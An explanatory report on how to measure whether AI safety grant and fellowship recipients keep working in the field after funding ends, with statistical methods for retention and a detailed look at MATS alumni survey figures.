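# Do researchers keep working on AI safety after their grants end?

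## Grants, fellowships and what may remain when they end

AI safety is the field of research and policy work that tries to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm. It includes AI alignment, governance, forecasting and information security. Alignment researchers study how to build systems that do what people intend, without harmful side effects, and that people can continue to oversee and correct. *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, a 2026 announcement from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), defines alignment in roughly this way. These researchers hope to prevent misalignment, in which an AI system pursues goals that nobody gave it and harms people in the process. Open Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research* (2025) lists 21 research areas that bear on the problem, from searching for inputs that make a model break its developers'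 rules to monitoring a model's internal activity for signs of harmful behaviour.

In 2017 only a few dozen people worked full time on reducing the risks of advanced AI, according to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. By 2025 there were more than a thousand, and 80,000 Hours credits much of the growth to deliberate recruiting and training. Foundations, governments and AI companies now pay researchers and trainees to start working on AI safety, usually for a few months to three years, and many of these funders hope the recipients will stay in the field. In this report, "award end" means the date the funding stops, and "persistence" means continued work on AI safety after that date.

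### Two kinds of award

A research grant to an academic pays for a project. The money normally goes to the university, which takes a share for overheads, and the professor spends the rest on students, staff and computing. In 2026 Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropic funder, offered such grants in two sizes, up to $1 million and $1 million to $5 million or more, over one to three years, with overheads capped at 10%. Its reviewers were to weigh the proposal's fit with a research agenda, rigour, likely impact, feasibility, team and cost, none of which concerns what the professor will do after the grant ends.

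Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, pays its fellows a stipend of $3,850 a week for four months, or about $65,000 in all, and gives them a mentor, a desk and a project. It accepts fellows regardless of previous experience. MATS, a mentored research programme in Berkeley, is another well-known fellowship for newcomers.

"Continuing" means different things for professors and fellows. A professor whose grant has run out still has a job and continues by staying on the same subject, whereas a fellow whose stipend has run out has no income and continues only if somebody offers a post or another award. A count that combines the two groups mixes professors' choices of topic with fellows' success in finding a job or funding.

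In December 2023, OpenAI launched *Superalignment Fast Grants*, which offered grants of $100,000 to $2 million to academic labs, nonprofits and individual researchers, and one-year fellowships of $150,000 to graduate students. Half of each fellowship was a stipend and half was for computing and research costs. OpenAI told applicants it hoped to pay the computing money directly to students, bypassing their universities, so that the students would decide how to use it. Paying students directly can help them considerably while doing little for their department.

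Some awards fit neither description. Open Philanthropy's 2025 call included access fees for commercial models, single projects of six months to two years, start-up packages for new academic labs, and seed money for new research organisations. A start-up package makes little sense unless the funder hopes the lab will continue for years after the money is spent.

### A finished project or lasting capacity

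Funding can produce finished projects and capacity for later work. A finished project might be a paper, a dataset, a test for models, a proof, or a finding that a promising idea does not work. It keeps whatever value it has even if its author never works on the subject again. Capacity includes people who know how to do the research, students in training, a group that meets every week, a course that runs every autumn, and software that other labs use.

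Scholars of science policy drew this distinction before AI safety grants were common. Bozeman, Dietz and Gaughan (2001) argued in *Scientific and technical human capital* that evaluators paid too much attention to a programme's discrete products and too little to scientists' careers and their sustained ability to contribute. They counted both a scientist's unwritten know-how and the colleagues the scientist draws on as capital.

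Bozeman and Rogers (2001), in *Strategic management of government-sponsored R&D portfolios*, looked for a trade-off between research output and training in case studies of basic research sponsored by the US Department of Energy. They ranked the projects by articles, patents and algorithms produced, then by the number of students supported, and correlated the rankings. Student support had almost no relation to articles (0.06) and none to patents (0.00). It had a weak negative relation to algorithms (−0.28), perhaps because algorithms tended to come from government laboratories, which had few students. This suggests that a project can train people without publishing less, though in a sample of 28 only a strong relation would have shown up clearly. The comparison with AI safety is limited because many of the energy projects had stable funding for a decade or more, and because the number of students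 a project supported doesn't show how many stayed in its field.

Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI* shows how one funder separates capacity building from other work. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of AI safety work, according to 80,000 Hours. Its capacity-building programme funds training, mentoring, events, local groups and media. It is unlikely to fund an academic lab's research in general, but may fund a training programme that the lab hosts. Coefficient Giving says the distinction is fuzzy and expects many grants to fall on both sides.

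The name of an award is a poor guide to what the funder will have when it ends, because a research grant can also train people and a fellowship for newcomers can also produce research. A professor with an ordinary research grant may train dozens of students, though 80,000 Hours adds that the professor has to care about mentoring. OpenAI (2026) announced a Safety Fellowship, running from September 2026 to February 2027, to "develop the next generation of talent", and it expects every fellow to finish with a paper, a dataset or something equally substantial.

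### The person, the group and the institution

Suppose a professor wins a two-year alignment grant and uses it to fund a doctoral student. The student learns the field, graduates as the money runs out and joins the safety team of an AI company. The professor cannot afford a replacement and gradually returns to an earlier topic, which is known as reversion. It is unclear whether the work persisted, because the student still works on safety but the professor does not.

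In this example, the student kept working on AI safety after the grant ended, but the university group did not. The university may also retain something from the grant if it still offers the AI safety course that the professor designed. The result would suit a funder that wanted more people working on safety, since there is now one more, but a funder that wanted research outside the companies got two years of it. The example is plausible because new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada went mainly into industry for about a decade, according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, although the growth in their number between 2022 and 2024 went to academia.

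A research group can also continue after its leader takes a job elsewhere. Sam Bowman led the Alignment Research Group at New York University from 2022 to 2024, by his own account, and now works on safety at Anthropic while on long-term leave from the university. NYU (2026) reported in July that Microsoft had given the group $25,000 for its research on language models, and named two other professors as its leaders alongside Bowman. Having more than one professor in charge presumably helped the group continue.

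A research centre can outlast its grant but shrink or change field. The US National Science Foundation supports its Engineering Research Centers, large university centres with industrial partners, for ten or eleven years and then stops. Williams and Lewis (2010), in *Post-Graduation Status of National Science Foundation Engineering Research Centers*, found that 27 of 33 such centres were still working centres after the funding ended. But more than 80% of the centres had less money than before, 62% had fewer faculty members and 57% had fewer graduate students. Two thirds of the survivors reported a change in their overall field of research or industry. Most of these answers came from the centres' directors, and the centres had been funded for far longer than the one to three years of an AI grant. Even so, the results suggest that the survival of a centre with "AI safety" in its name shows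 little unless someone also checks who works there and on what.

### Still in the field, or there because of the grant

A person who works on AI safety three years after a fellowship may do so because of the fellowship, or may have been certain to end up in the field anyway. Programmes choose applicants who already care about the subject, so the second explanation is plausible for a large share of any cohort.

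BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety, has reached more than 7,000 people, and nearly 1,000 of them now have full-time jobs in the field. 80,000 Hours calculates that if the courses made each of those people only about 10% more likely to join, BlueDot is responsible for the equivalent of nearly 100 careers. If p is someone's chance of entering the field without the course and q is their chance with it, the course accounts for a share (q − p)/q of the people who entered. When q is 10% higher than p, that share is one eleventh, or about 91 careers in 1,000. If the course doubled everyone's chances, the share would be half, or 500 careers. The 10% is an assumption made for illustration. Estimating the real figure requires a comparison with similar people who did not take the course, because a survey of alumni alone would look the same in both cases.

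In *The case for AI safety capacity building work* (2026), Asya Bergal describes a survey that her team at Coefficient Giving ran in 2023. Of 329 respondents, 60% named a programme or organisation that the team was funding among the four main influences on their careers. This is decent evidence that programmes influence people who are in the field, but it cannot show how many stay. The team surveyed people who were already working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to, so the sample mostly excluded those who had tried the work and left.

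One former grantee whom Bergal quotes would probably have found a way into AI governance anyway, but credits a career grant and a fellowship with making it happen much faster. The benefit of the awards in this case is the time saved. Judging them by whether the grantee stayed in the field would overstate that benefit, because it would attribute the whole career to the awards.

In its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017), Open Philanthropy had become more worried about proposals that nominally address safety while the researchers carry on with what they would have done anyway. These researchers will appear to keep working on safety after their grants end, because the grants never changed what they worked on.

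### Is persistence the right test?

A short project can be worth its cost even if the researcher then leaves AI safety. OpenAI asked its 2023 grantees for a brief email every quarter and public results at the end, and for nothing afterwards. An economist who spends two years on a useful theorem about supervising AI systems and then goes back to auctions has delivered what such a funder paid for. The Alignment Project, UK AISI's grant programme, funds economists and mathematicians among others, and some of them may well be more useful working on AI safety briefly than moving into it permanently.

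Leaving can also be the right decision for the person. On LessWrong, a discussion site where many AI safety researchers write, one commenter on Bergal's post described meeting dozens of people who seemed pressured to work on AI whatever their skills or interests. Someone replied, agreeing that the field makes no sense for some people, and mentioned that Kairos, which runs a mentoring programme, had tried to word its decision emails to nudge such applicants towards other options. 80,000 Hours lists steering people away from more useful work as one way field-building does harm. A fellowship that helps someone discover a poor fit in four months, before they start a five-year doctorate, helps that person, even though their leaving lowers its retention rate, the share of the cohort still in the field.

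It can also be hard to tell whether someone has left the field. Rachel Weinberg took a semester off to study AI safety, decided that research did not interest her and worked as a web developer for a while. She later founded The Curve, a conference about AI, and worked on other field-building projects. A count of researchers would record her as having left, while a count of everyone in the field would include her in some years and not others.

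A newer objection is that human research capacity may not stay valuable for long. Another LessWrong commenter guessed that perhaps half of the people who take up AI safety in the next year will never catch up with AI systems in research ability. If that is right, the later decades of a career are worth much less than funders used to assume. Others in the thread answered that most of the field's impact does not come from research, and that newcomers often do useful work within a year. The second answer is a good defence of training programmes, but it is based on quick results rather than lasting capacity.

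Funders themselves have given lasting effects as a reason for their grants. Open Philanthropy described its contribution to the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, an early round of awards for academic work on AI safety, as "primarily aimed at helping grow and develop the field". OpenAI wrote in 2023 that it was "especially excited to bring new people into the field". A field does not grow for long if newcomers leave when their awards end, so whether recipients keep working on AI safety is a fair test of awards justified this way. Some must stay for the awards to succeed, though that alone is never enough. A grant intended only to produce a result should be judged by that result.

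The claim is most explicit in the multiplier argument, which Bergal calls the naive case for capacity building. According to this argument, if you spend a little time persuading an equally talented friend to do the same work as you for the rest of their life, you almost double your impact. If careers last 40 years and the friend stays for all 40, the two of you contribute nearly 80 years of work instead of 40. If the friend leaves after five years, the total is about 45, a gain of an eighth. If the friend would have joined a year later anyway and stays to the end, the gain is one year. Bergal says that the argument depends on how good your own work would have been and how easily you can persuade others, and her survey bears on the second. The gain depends just as much on how long people stay.

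Funders have not always collected evidence on the long-term benefits they cite as reasons for their grants. GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), written when Open Philanthropy was still closely tied to the charity evaluator, explained the reasons for the 2015 contribution. The staff thought the full benefits lay in the long-term development of the field, so they did not expect to be able to say with confidence how well the projects were succeeding. In the meantime, they planned to track research output, such as publications and conference presentations.

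## How to measure whether researchers continue

Publications and presentations show what grantees produced. To summarise whether grantees stayed in AI safety, evaluators usually report a retention rate. Two evaluators can follow the same cohort without error and report very different rates, because the rate depends on whom they include, which work they count, the date they measure from and where they get the data.

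### Whom and what to count

Suppose a fellowship admits 50 people and 45 of them finish. A year later, 30 of the 45 answer a survey, and 24 of those say they work on AI safety. The retention rate is 80% of those who answered, 53% of those who finished, or 48% of those admitted. A funder who paid for 50 places should want the rate calculated out of all 50. The two lower figures count everyone who didn't answer as having left, which is probably too harsh. If three of the six respondents outside the field are finishing degrees, and the evaluator excludes them because they haven't looked for a job yet, the rate among respondents rises from 80% to 89%.

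Studies based on publications can lose much of their sample before the analysis begins. Madsen (2021), in *Powerful Priorities or Inbuilt Incentives?*, linked 31,839 British research grants to their holders' papers to compare the holders' topics before, during and after each grant. The comparison needs papers from all three periods, so the main sample kept only the 10,475 grants whose holders had published at least two papers in each. Raising the minimum to five left 5,501. Both samples exclude researchers who stopped publishing when the money ran out. That is reasonable in a study of topic choice, but it means the samples can't show how many people stayed in research.

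Evaluators also can't find some researchers in publication databases. Heyard and Hottenrott (2020), in *The Value of Research Funding for Knowledge Creation and Dissemination*, found a usable database identifier for 78% of the Swiss grant applicants they wanted to study. People with short or interrupted publication records are plausibly harder to find, and if so, leaving them out would overstate the share of researchers who continue.

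The definition of safety work matters at least as much. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) used language models to sort 69,290 conference papers into AI safety, AI ethics, reliability and general machine learning, with one label per paper. Silva defined safety as aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against dangers such as misuse and loss of control, and put work on the robustness of narrower models under reliability. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used a broader definition. They searched for 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords, then had a language model remove irrelevant papers. Of 1,882 papers that count as safety by their method, only 27.3% also met Silva's definition.

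A professor who has spent ten years making image classifiers robust could therefore be listed as a veteran safety researcher in one dataset and be absent from the other. A broad definition tends to raise the retention rate, because more of what people do after an award counts as safety work. It also raises the share of people who were already doing safety work before the award, so the award could have changed less.

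Jobs can also be hard to classify as AI safety work. An engineer at an AI company may spend half the week improving a model and the other half testing it for dangerous behaviour. Evaluators also have to decide whether to count civil servants who work on AI policy and people who run courses. Any sensible rule works for comparing cohorts, as long as the evaluator chooses it before looking at the results and applies it to every year.

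### When to start the clock

Measuring retention from the start of an award can count researchers as having continued while the award is still paying them. One year after a four-month fellowship begins, the fellows have been without the stipend for eight months. But two years after a three-year grant begins, the professor is still spending the money, so the retention rate would be close to 100% and mean very little. The planned end date can also mislead, since universities often get permission to spend a grant over a longer period.

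Follow-on funding makes it harder to define when an award ends. A fellow whose programme extends the stipend by six months has not yet had to choose whether to stay in the field without it, which is the choice the retention rate is meant to measure. A fellow who wins a grant from another funder has stayed, but may leave when that grant ends. The cleanest solution is to measure retention from the date the first funder stops paying, and to report separately how many of those still in the field depend on another temporary award.

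Retention rates also need a stated time span, because people leave over time. In *Quantifying attrition in science* (2024), Kwiek and Szymula followed 142,776 scientists in 38 countries who first published in 2000. About a third had stopped publishing within five years and about half within ten. *Survivors in science* (2025) estimates that the chance of still publishing after 19 years was 29.4% for women and 33.6% for men. If two thirds of an AI safety programme's alumni were still working on AI safety after five years, its retention would be roughly the same as in science generally, but the same rate after six months would be poor.

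### Surveys, profiles and missing answers

In a survey, former grantees can report part-time work, unpublished work and work that doesn't fit their job title. But respondents decide whether their work counts as AI safety, and some grantees never reply. Career profiles on sites such as LinkedIn cover many of those who don't reply, but people update them late, so someone who recently left the field may still appear to work in it. A job title such as "research engineer" also doesn't show what someone works on. Papers are dated and show what someone worked on, but they cover only people who publish.

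When some alumni don't answer a survey, we can still calculate the lowest and highest retention rates that fit the answers. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, set out the method for election polls. Let r be the share of alumni who answer and m the share of respondents who are still in the field. The retention rate is lowest, at m × r, if every non-respondent has left the field, and highest, at m × r + (1 − r), if they have all stayed.

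In the invented fellowship, 30 of the 45 who finished answered, and 24 were still in the field. The true rate for all 45 is therefore between 24/45 (53%) and 39/45 (87%). The gap of 33 points is the share who didn't answer. A programme with 4,500 alumni and the same response rate would have the same gap, because we can't learn from respondents' answers, however many there are, whether the others stayed in the field.

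If one number is needed, Dominitz and Manski recommend the midpoint of the possible range, here 70%, which can be wrong by at most 17 points. The 80% among respondents could be wrong by as much as 27 points. They cite a 2024 *New York Times* poll that reported a margin of error of 2.8 points, although only about 1.4% of the voters its callers tried to reach took part. That margin covered only sampling error, so it left out any error from nonresponse.

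Career profiles can narrow the range. If the evaluator finds 10 of the 15 missing alumni online and 4 of them work on safety, the bounds tighten to 62% and 73%. It is reasonable to guess that people who have left are less likely to answer, which would put the true figure in the lower half of the range, though busy people who stayed may ignore surveys too. The bounds also depend on respondents' own answers, so they will be too high if respondents define safety work too broadly.

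### People who have not been out long enough

Data can also be missing because awards end at different times. Suppose an evaluator wants a two-year retention rate for 40 grantees. Eight stop working on AI safety within a year of their awards ending. Another ten are still working on it after a year, but their awards ended too recently to follow them any longer. Of the remaining 22, four stop in the second year and 18 continue. The two-year outcomes of the ten recent grantees are unknown, which statisticians call right-censoring.

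Counting everyone not known to have left gives 28/40, or 70%. This is the highest possible figure, because it counts all ten recent grantees who stayed for the first year as staying for the second. Excluding those ten gives 18/30, or 60%, which is probably too low because any recent grantees who left during their first year are still included.

The Kaplan-Meier estimate uses each person's data for as long as the evaluator can follow them. In the first year, 32 of 40 people stay (80%). In the second year, 18 of the 22 people under observation stay (about 82%). The estimated share who stay through both years is therefore 0.80 × 18/22, or about 65%. The result is the same as if the ten recent grantees had stayed through their second year at the same rate as the 22, which is about eight of the ten.

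That assumption can be wrong. If companies have stopped hiring, recent grantees may leave faster than earlier ones did. If the evaluator lost track of the ten because they stopped answering emails, some may already have left. The group is also small, so the usual 95% confidence interval around the 65% is wide, from about 49% to 82%.

Evaluators also need a rule for deciding when someone has left. Kwiek and Szymula had data up to 2022 but treated anyone whose last paper was from 2019 or later as censored, because they might well publish again. Only 1.1% of the men and 1.5% of the women in their 2000 cohort typically published as rarely as every fourth year, so a four-year gap is decent evidence that a scientist has stopped.

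Under the standard method, anyone who leaves the field counts as a permanent loss, even if they later return. Rachel Weinberg, for example, would count as lost from the moment she took up web development, despite her later work on The Curve. In a field where people leave and come back, evaluators should also report the share of the cohort working in it each year.

### How much of a shift lasts

Professors seldom stop doing research when a grant ends, so for them the useful question is how far they go back to their old topics. One way to measure this is to take the share of a researcher's papers on AI safety before, during and after the grant, and calculate the retained shift:

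(after − before) / (during − before)

If 10% of a professor's papers were on safety before the grant, 60% during it and 25% after it, the retained shift is (25 − 10)/(60 − 10), or 0.30. A value of 0 means the professor returned to the pre-grant share, and a value of 1 means the professor kept the whole change.

The ratio is unreliable when a grant barely changes a researcher's share of safety papers. A professor whose share goes from 55% before the grant to 60% during it and 50% afterwards has a retained shift of −1, even though the share hardly moved. Such small changes will be common if funders choose people who already work on AI safety. Calculating the ratio from group averages is therefore safer than averaging individual ratios. Reporting the number of papers also helps, because 25% could mean one paper out of four.

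Even a large retained shift may have little to do with the grant. Silva found that safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers at ten conferences in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, so many researchers without safety grants must have moved towards the subject in those years. Suppose matched researchers without grants also started at 10% and rose to 20%. The professor's 25% is then only 5 percentage points above theirs, and two thirds of the professor's 15-point increase would have happened without the grant.

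Brady, Traag and colleagues use this correction in *Research funding landscape analysis and effects of targeted funding for societal challenges*. They compare how recipients' topics change after targeted grants with how they change after open grants, for which researchers propose their own topics. Their data cover more than 10,000 targeted grants and more than 80,000 open ones. The comparison removes trends that affect both groups, but it can't show what recipients would have done without a grant.

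### Measuring topics without a safety label

Researchers who study other sciences often measure how similar a person's work is in different periods, which avoids having to label each paper as on or off a topic. Madsen used citations. A map of 20 million papers, grouped by which papers cite which, assigned each paper to one of 868 topics. For each researcher and period, the share of papers in every topic forms a list of numbers. The cosine similarity of two lists P and Q is

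Σ PᵢQᵢ / (√ΣPᵢ² × √ΣQᵢ²)

and runs from 0, when the periods have no topic in common, to 1, when the shares are identical.

Cosine similarity can hide a change that a funder would care about. Suppose the professor's papers are sorted into only two topics, safety and everything else, and safety's share is 10% before the grant and 25% after it. The cosine similarity of the two periods is 0.98, which looks like almost complete reversion, even though the share of safety papers is 2.5 times what it was.

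Similarity scores also depend on the size of the topics. When Madsen switched to a finer map with 3,972 topics, the average similarity between papers from before and during open grants fell from 0.66 to 0.58, although the papers were the same. Scores are therefore comparable only if they come from the same map.

Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, compared text instead. They took the titles and abstracts of researchers' papers, removed common words, reduced the rest to their stems and gave more weight to rare ones. An algorithm then used words that tend to occur together to place each paper and the funder's call for proposals in a space of 200 themes, where texts that are closer together are more similar. Because the call is a fixed target, the method shows both whether researchers moved and whether they moved towards what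 the funder wanted. Its weakness is that researchers can pick up a funder's vocabulary without changing their work very much.

Text and citations can also give different results. *Detecting Invisible Triangular Citations in Biomedical Research* compared the similarity of papers' text with the number of references they shared. The two clearly rose together only when text similarity was above about 0.46, on a scale with a maximum of 1. The choice of method could therefore change the answer for loosely related papers, which matter a lot when a researcher is halfway between two fields.

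Measuring persistence by how closely researchers' new papers resemble their earlier ones is particularly risky in a fast-moving field. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, studied more than 5,000 machine-learning researchers before and after deep learning took over the field from 2012. Those who stuck closely to their earlier work published more papers, but the papers had less impact. Many who changed topics were still doing machine learning. Similarly, someone who has worked on AI safety for ten years may have moved from abstract theory to testing language models, and this measure would wrongly count them as having left the field.

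### What papers leave out

Papers appear months or years after the work they describe. Heyard and Hottenrott point out that much project funding pays doctoral students and postdocs, who need training before they have results to publish. As a result, some papers published after a grant ends describe work it paid for. Suppose a third of the professor's later papers come from work done under the grant, and 60% of those are on safety. Even if the professor immediately returned to the old 10%, about 27% of the later papers would be on safety. The retained shift would be 0.33, so delay alone could produce the 0.30 in the example.

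Madsen dealt with this by assigning papers to the grant if researchers had reported them as its results, regardless of publication date. This method depends on researchers reporting honestly and completely, and they have some reason to credit a grant with work it didn't fund. Where no such reports exist, an evaluator can exclude papers from the first year or two after the grant ends, but then has to wait longer to measure whether researchers continued.

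A researcher who moves to an AI company may build safeguards or test models full time but publish nothing, so a study that tracks publications can wrongly count them as having left the field. Kwiek and Szymula acknowledge that their definition of leaving science includes people who go on to do research in firms. In AI safety, such a definition could reverse a study's result, since a company job is one of the outcomes many programmes hope for.

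Most databases also leave out forum posts, although some safety researchers share much of their work on sites such as LessWrong. Roytburg and Miller left out preprints too, which are papers posted online before peer review, partly to avoid counting a preprint and its conference version as two pieces of work. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review of the field, found 2,666 papers in two large databases. It then followed leads from 11 influential papers to catch work without peer review, which added 117 papers. The small addition doesn't show that little is missing, because the second search started from so few papers.

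The words researchers use to describe their work also change. Once a subject becomes fashionable, researchers have a reason to name it in their abstracts, and a keyword search will count the new wording as new interest. The search can also miss safety work if a topic becomes so ordinary that researchers stop calling it safety. People or a language model can reduce these errors by reclassifying all the papers under one definition, without knowing who had a grant.

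Finally, a paper's authors seldom do equal shares of the work. A professor is usually listed as an author on students' papers, so the professor's count of safety papers falls when a student who worked on safety graduates, even if the professor spends as much time on the subject as before.

### Whom to compare recipients with

Rejected applicants are an obvious comparison group because they also wanted the award, but reviewers presumably rejected them for reasons that also affect whether people stay in the field, such as a weaker record or less commitment. Heyard and Hottenrott reduced this problem by pairing each winner with a rejected applicant from the same year and research area who had similar reviewer scores and a similar estimated chance of winning.

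Applying for a grant may change what people work on, even if they don't win. Applicants read about the subject, find collaborators and plan a project, which they may then pursue with other money. Mancuso and Broström found that rejected applicants in Sweden moved towards the funder's topic about as much as winners did. If the same happens in AI safety, comparing winners with rejected applicants would measure the effect of winning but not the effect of applying, which both groups share.

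A comparison with people who never applied can capture both effects. Mancuso and Broström matched applicants with Swedish scientists active in the same subjects, using characteristics such as seniority, gender, publications and how close their work had been to the topic of the funding call in each of the previous five years. This method can't account for who was already planning to change subject, because publication databases don't record it. People with such plans are more likely to apply, so the comparison will tend to count moves they would have made anyway as effects of the funding. This seems to me a serious objection for fellowships open to newcomers, who may have no papers to match on.

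The most convincing comparison is between applicants who narrowly won a grant and those who narrowly missed one. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared 561 early-career scientists who narrowly won a grant from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) with 623 who narrowly missed one. The two groups were similar beforehand on every characteristic the study measured. Narrowly missing a grant raised a scientist's chance of disappearing from the NIH's grant system over the next ten years by about 12.6 percentage points.

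Disappearing from the NIH system means no longer applying for or receiving NIH grants, so some of these scientists may have continued with other money. The near-misses who stayed also had funding. In the first five years they received $0.27 million less per person from the NIH than the winners did, and the gap then closed. The study therefore estimates the effect of getting a grant late or never, which is a smaller difference than that between having funding and having none.

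Near-miss results also apply only to people near the cut-off, as Heyard and Hottenrott note. An outstanding applicant might have stayed in AI safety without the award, even if a marginal one might have needed it. And the method needs many applicants with similar scores. With 50 people on each side of the cut-off and about 65% of them staying, the margin of error on the difference would be roughly 19 percentage points, too wide to detect an effect as large as the one at the NIH. A small programme would have to pool several cohorts, which it could do only if it had kept reviewers' scores and stayed in touch with rejected applicants.

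## What MATS fellows did after the programme

MATS has published more about its alumni than most AI safety training programmes. It pairs fellows, whom it used to call scholars, with mentors who supervise a project. The mentors are experienced researchers from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and smaller research organisations. According to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*, the winter 2027 programme takes 40 hours a week for 12 weeks, in Berkeley and London. Each fellow gets a $19,200 stipend, $24,000 for computing, and free housing and food.

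Fellows can apply to stay on after the main programme. In its call for the autumn 2026 programme, MATS said that more than 80% of fellows get an extension of 6 to 12 months, with a stipend of $7,680 a month. Someone with a 12-month extension therefore has nearly 15 months of funding in total, and MATS is still paying most of the cohort three months after the main programme ends. The 2024 extension lasted only four months, and fellows had to find their own funding for it.

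### The 2024 survey

In early and mid-2024, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from the winter of 2021–22 to the summer of 2023. Seventy-two people answered, a response rate of 46%. Of these, 49% were working or interning on AI alignment or control (keeping AI systems from doing serious harm even if they are misaligned). Another 29% were doing alignment research independently. Together, the two groups make up 78% of respondents, or 56 people.

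A response rate of 46% implies about 157 alumni, of whom roughly 85 didn't answer. The retention rate would be 36% (56/157) if none of the 85 had continued and 90% (141/157) if all of them had. Dominitz and Manski recommend using the midpoint, which is 63% and could be wrong by up to 27 points in either direction. Counting only people with a job or internship would give a range of 22% to 76%.

The 78% may be slightly too low even for the people who answered. One respondent was a first-year graduate student at Oxford, continuing research that began at MATS. Another had returned to a PhD at Imperial and was trying to turn an idea from the programme into a thesis project. MATS doesn't say which category these two chose, and they might have ticked something other than alignment work. Most funders would say that a postdoc who worked on other topics and thought about alignment in their spare time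 had left the field.

Respondents had also been out of the programme for anywhere from several months to about two years. MATS reported one figure for all of them, so the survey can't show whether more alumni leave AI safety work as time passes.

Publications are weaker evidence that fellows kept working on alignment. MATS found that 68% of alumni had published alignment research during or since the programme, but that would include someone who published during the fellowship and never worked on alignment again. The most common kind of publication was a LessWrong post, which 45% had written and which most publication databases would miss.

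MATS later corrected its figure for alumni working on AI capabilities, which means making AI systems more powerful. It had first reported five such alumni, or 7%. Two of them had not completed the programme before the winter of 2023–24, so they fell outside the survey. Two others first answered in September 2024, after MATS had stopped collecting data for its statistics. The corrected figure is one person out of 72, or 1.4%. Including the two late answers would give 3 out of 74, or 4.1%, but MATS argues that this would be misleading because it also left out several other alumni who answered late.

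That argument is fair, and the job descriptions make the correction seem even less important. MATS lists one of the three alumni as having been on Anthropic's pretraining team, which handles the first and largest stage of training a model. Another worked on "alignment and pretraining" at the same company, and the third worked on start-ups meant to improve AI safety. Only the first is plainly a capabilities job. The people who didn't answer matter far more to the estimate. If one in ten of them had gone into capabilities, the true share would be about 6%.

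### Five months after the extension

A smaller follow-up covers people who had stayed on for an extension after the winter 2023–24 programme. That programme had 63 scholars, according to MATS's retrospective by Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues. Fifty applied for the extension, which ran from April to July 2024, and 36 got in. MATS required a mentor's endorsement, a strong research plan and independent funding, generally from the Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to individuals, or from Open Philanthropy. Everyone in this group had therefore already passed a second round of selection and won support from another funder.

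About five months after the extension, MATS surveyed and interviewed 18 of the 36 fellows. It found that eleven (61%) were working full time on AI safety, four (22%) were doing some safety-related work and three (17%) had not found employment. Depending on what the other 18 were doing, between 31% and 81% of all 36 were working full time on safety, and between 42% and 92% were doing at least some safety work.

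Most of the eleven and the four did not have jobs at safety organisations. A third of the 18 were independent researchers and 22% were doing PhDs. The summary of MATS's report puts 6% at technical safety organisations, while the body puts about 17% at "established orgs". These categories may differ, but the gap is only two people, so percentages from a group this small are weak evidence.

Sixteen scholars described their plans near the end of the extension, and almost all hoped to join an existing safety organisation. Where MATS could compare plans with outcomes, it found no clear case of a scholar who had aimed for a frontier lab (a company that builds the most advanced models) getting the job they wanted. One person did join such a company, but in a technical role outside safety. Two people who had planned to start or continue a PhD did so, one scholar co-founded a new safety organisation,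 and another got a job at an existing one.

MATS attributed the unemployment partly to shortcomings in how it prepared scholars for what came next, and partly to a shortage of posts. Some scholars had no back-up plan, and some lacked the skills or research experience employers wanted. None of this suggests the three without work had lost interest in AI safety. A retention rate for newcomers depends heavily on how many posts and grants are available when they finish, so the same programme could have a much higher or lower rate in a different year.

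The 29% of respondents to the 2024 survey who were independent researchers are the hardest to classify. They were still in the field, but many may have been living on another temporary grant, which would only have postponed having to find lasting work. One respondent had been applying for AI safety jobs for years and found short-term grants too stressful. Another called independent research "incredibly grueling and lonesome" and said connections made at MATS kept them committed to it.

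### From 80% to 75%

In a 2025 call for applications, MATS said that 80% of alumni who had graduated before 2025 were working on AI safety or security. In its call for the summer 2026 programme, MATS gave no graduation cut-off and said that about 80% of alumni worked directly in the area. Its home page still gave 80% in mid-2026, when more than 527 researchers had been through the programme. By early December 2026, its website gave 75% for alumni from before 2026.

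MATS published these figures without describing its method, including how many alumni it had traced, when it had checked, and what it counted as security work. The category is worded more broadly than "alignment/control" in the 2024 survey, and the broader wording may have raised the rate.

The later percentages may come from MATS's own research into individual alumni. When a reader asked in 2024 how many alumni worked at AI companies, MATS replied that it was separately researching where each alumnus had ended up, because the survey was incomplete and the information was usually public. If so, non-response is a much smaller problem than it was in the survey, and the main sources of error would be out-of-date profiles and vague job titles.

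The 80% figure also provides a rough check on the survey. If it applied to the 157 alumni of the first four programmes, about 126 of them would have been in the field. Of those, 56 had answered the survey, leaving 70 of the 85 who hadn't. That would put 82% of non-respondents in the field, compared with 78% of respondents, so non-respondents would have been no more likely to have left. The true rate would also be well above 63%, the midpoint of the 36% to 90% range. The check is crude because the 80% covers more cohorts, a later date and a broader category, but it makes the bottom of that range look very unlikely.

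Dropping the pre-2025 cut-off may have inflated the figure. When MATS published its 2025 call, 75 of the 98 researchers in its latest programme were continuing into a six-month extension. They would have made up about a sixth of the 446 fellows MATS counted when it opened applications for summer 2026. If MATS included them as alumni working in AI safety, it was counting people it still supported, a problem the pre-2025 figure avoids.

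The rate may have fallen to 75% because the newer figure includes everyone who finished in 2025, and they have had less time to find work. If they made up a third of the total and the older alumni had stayed at 80%, a rate of 65% among the newcomers would bring the average down to 75%. Alternatively, older alumni may have started to leave, or MATS may have changed how it counts. Rates for each cohort, one and two years after its last stipend, would distinguish these explanations. A single average for a growing programme is weighted towards recent graduates, and the first four programmes account for only about a third of the fellows MATS had counted by the end of 2025.

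### Who gets in

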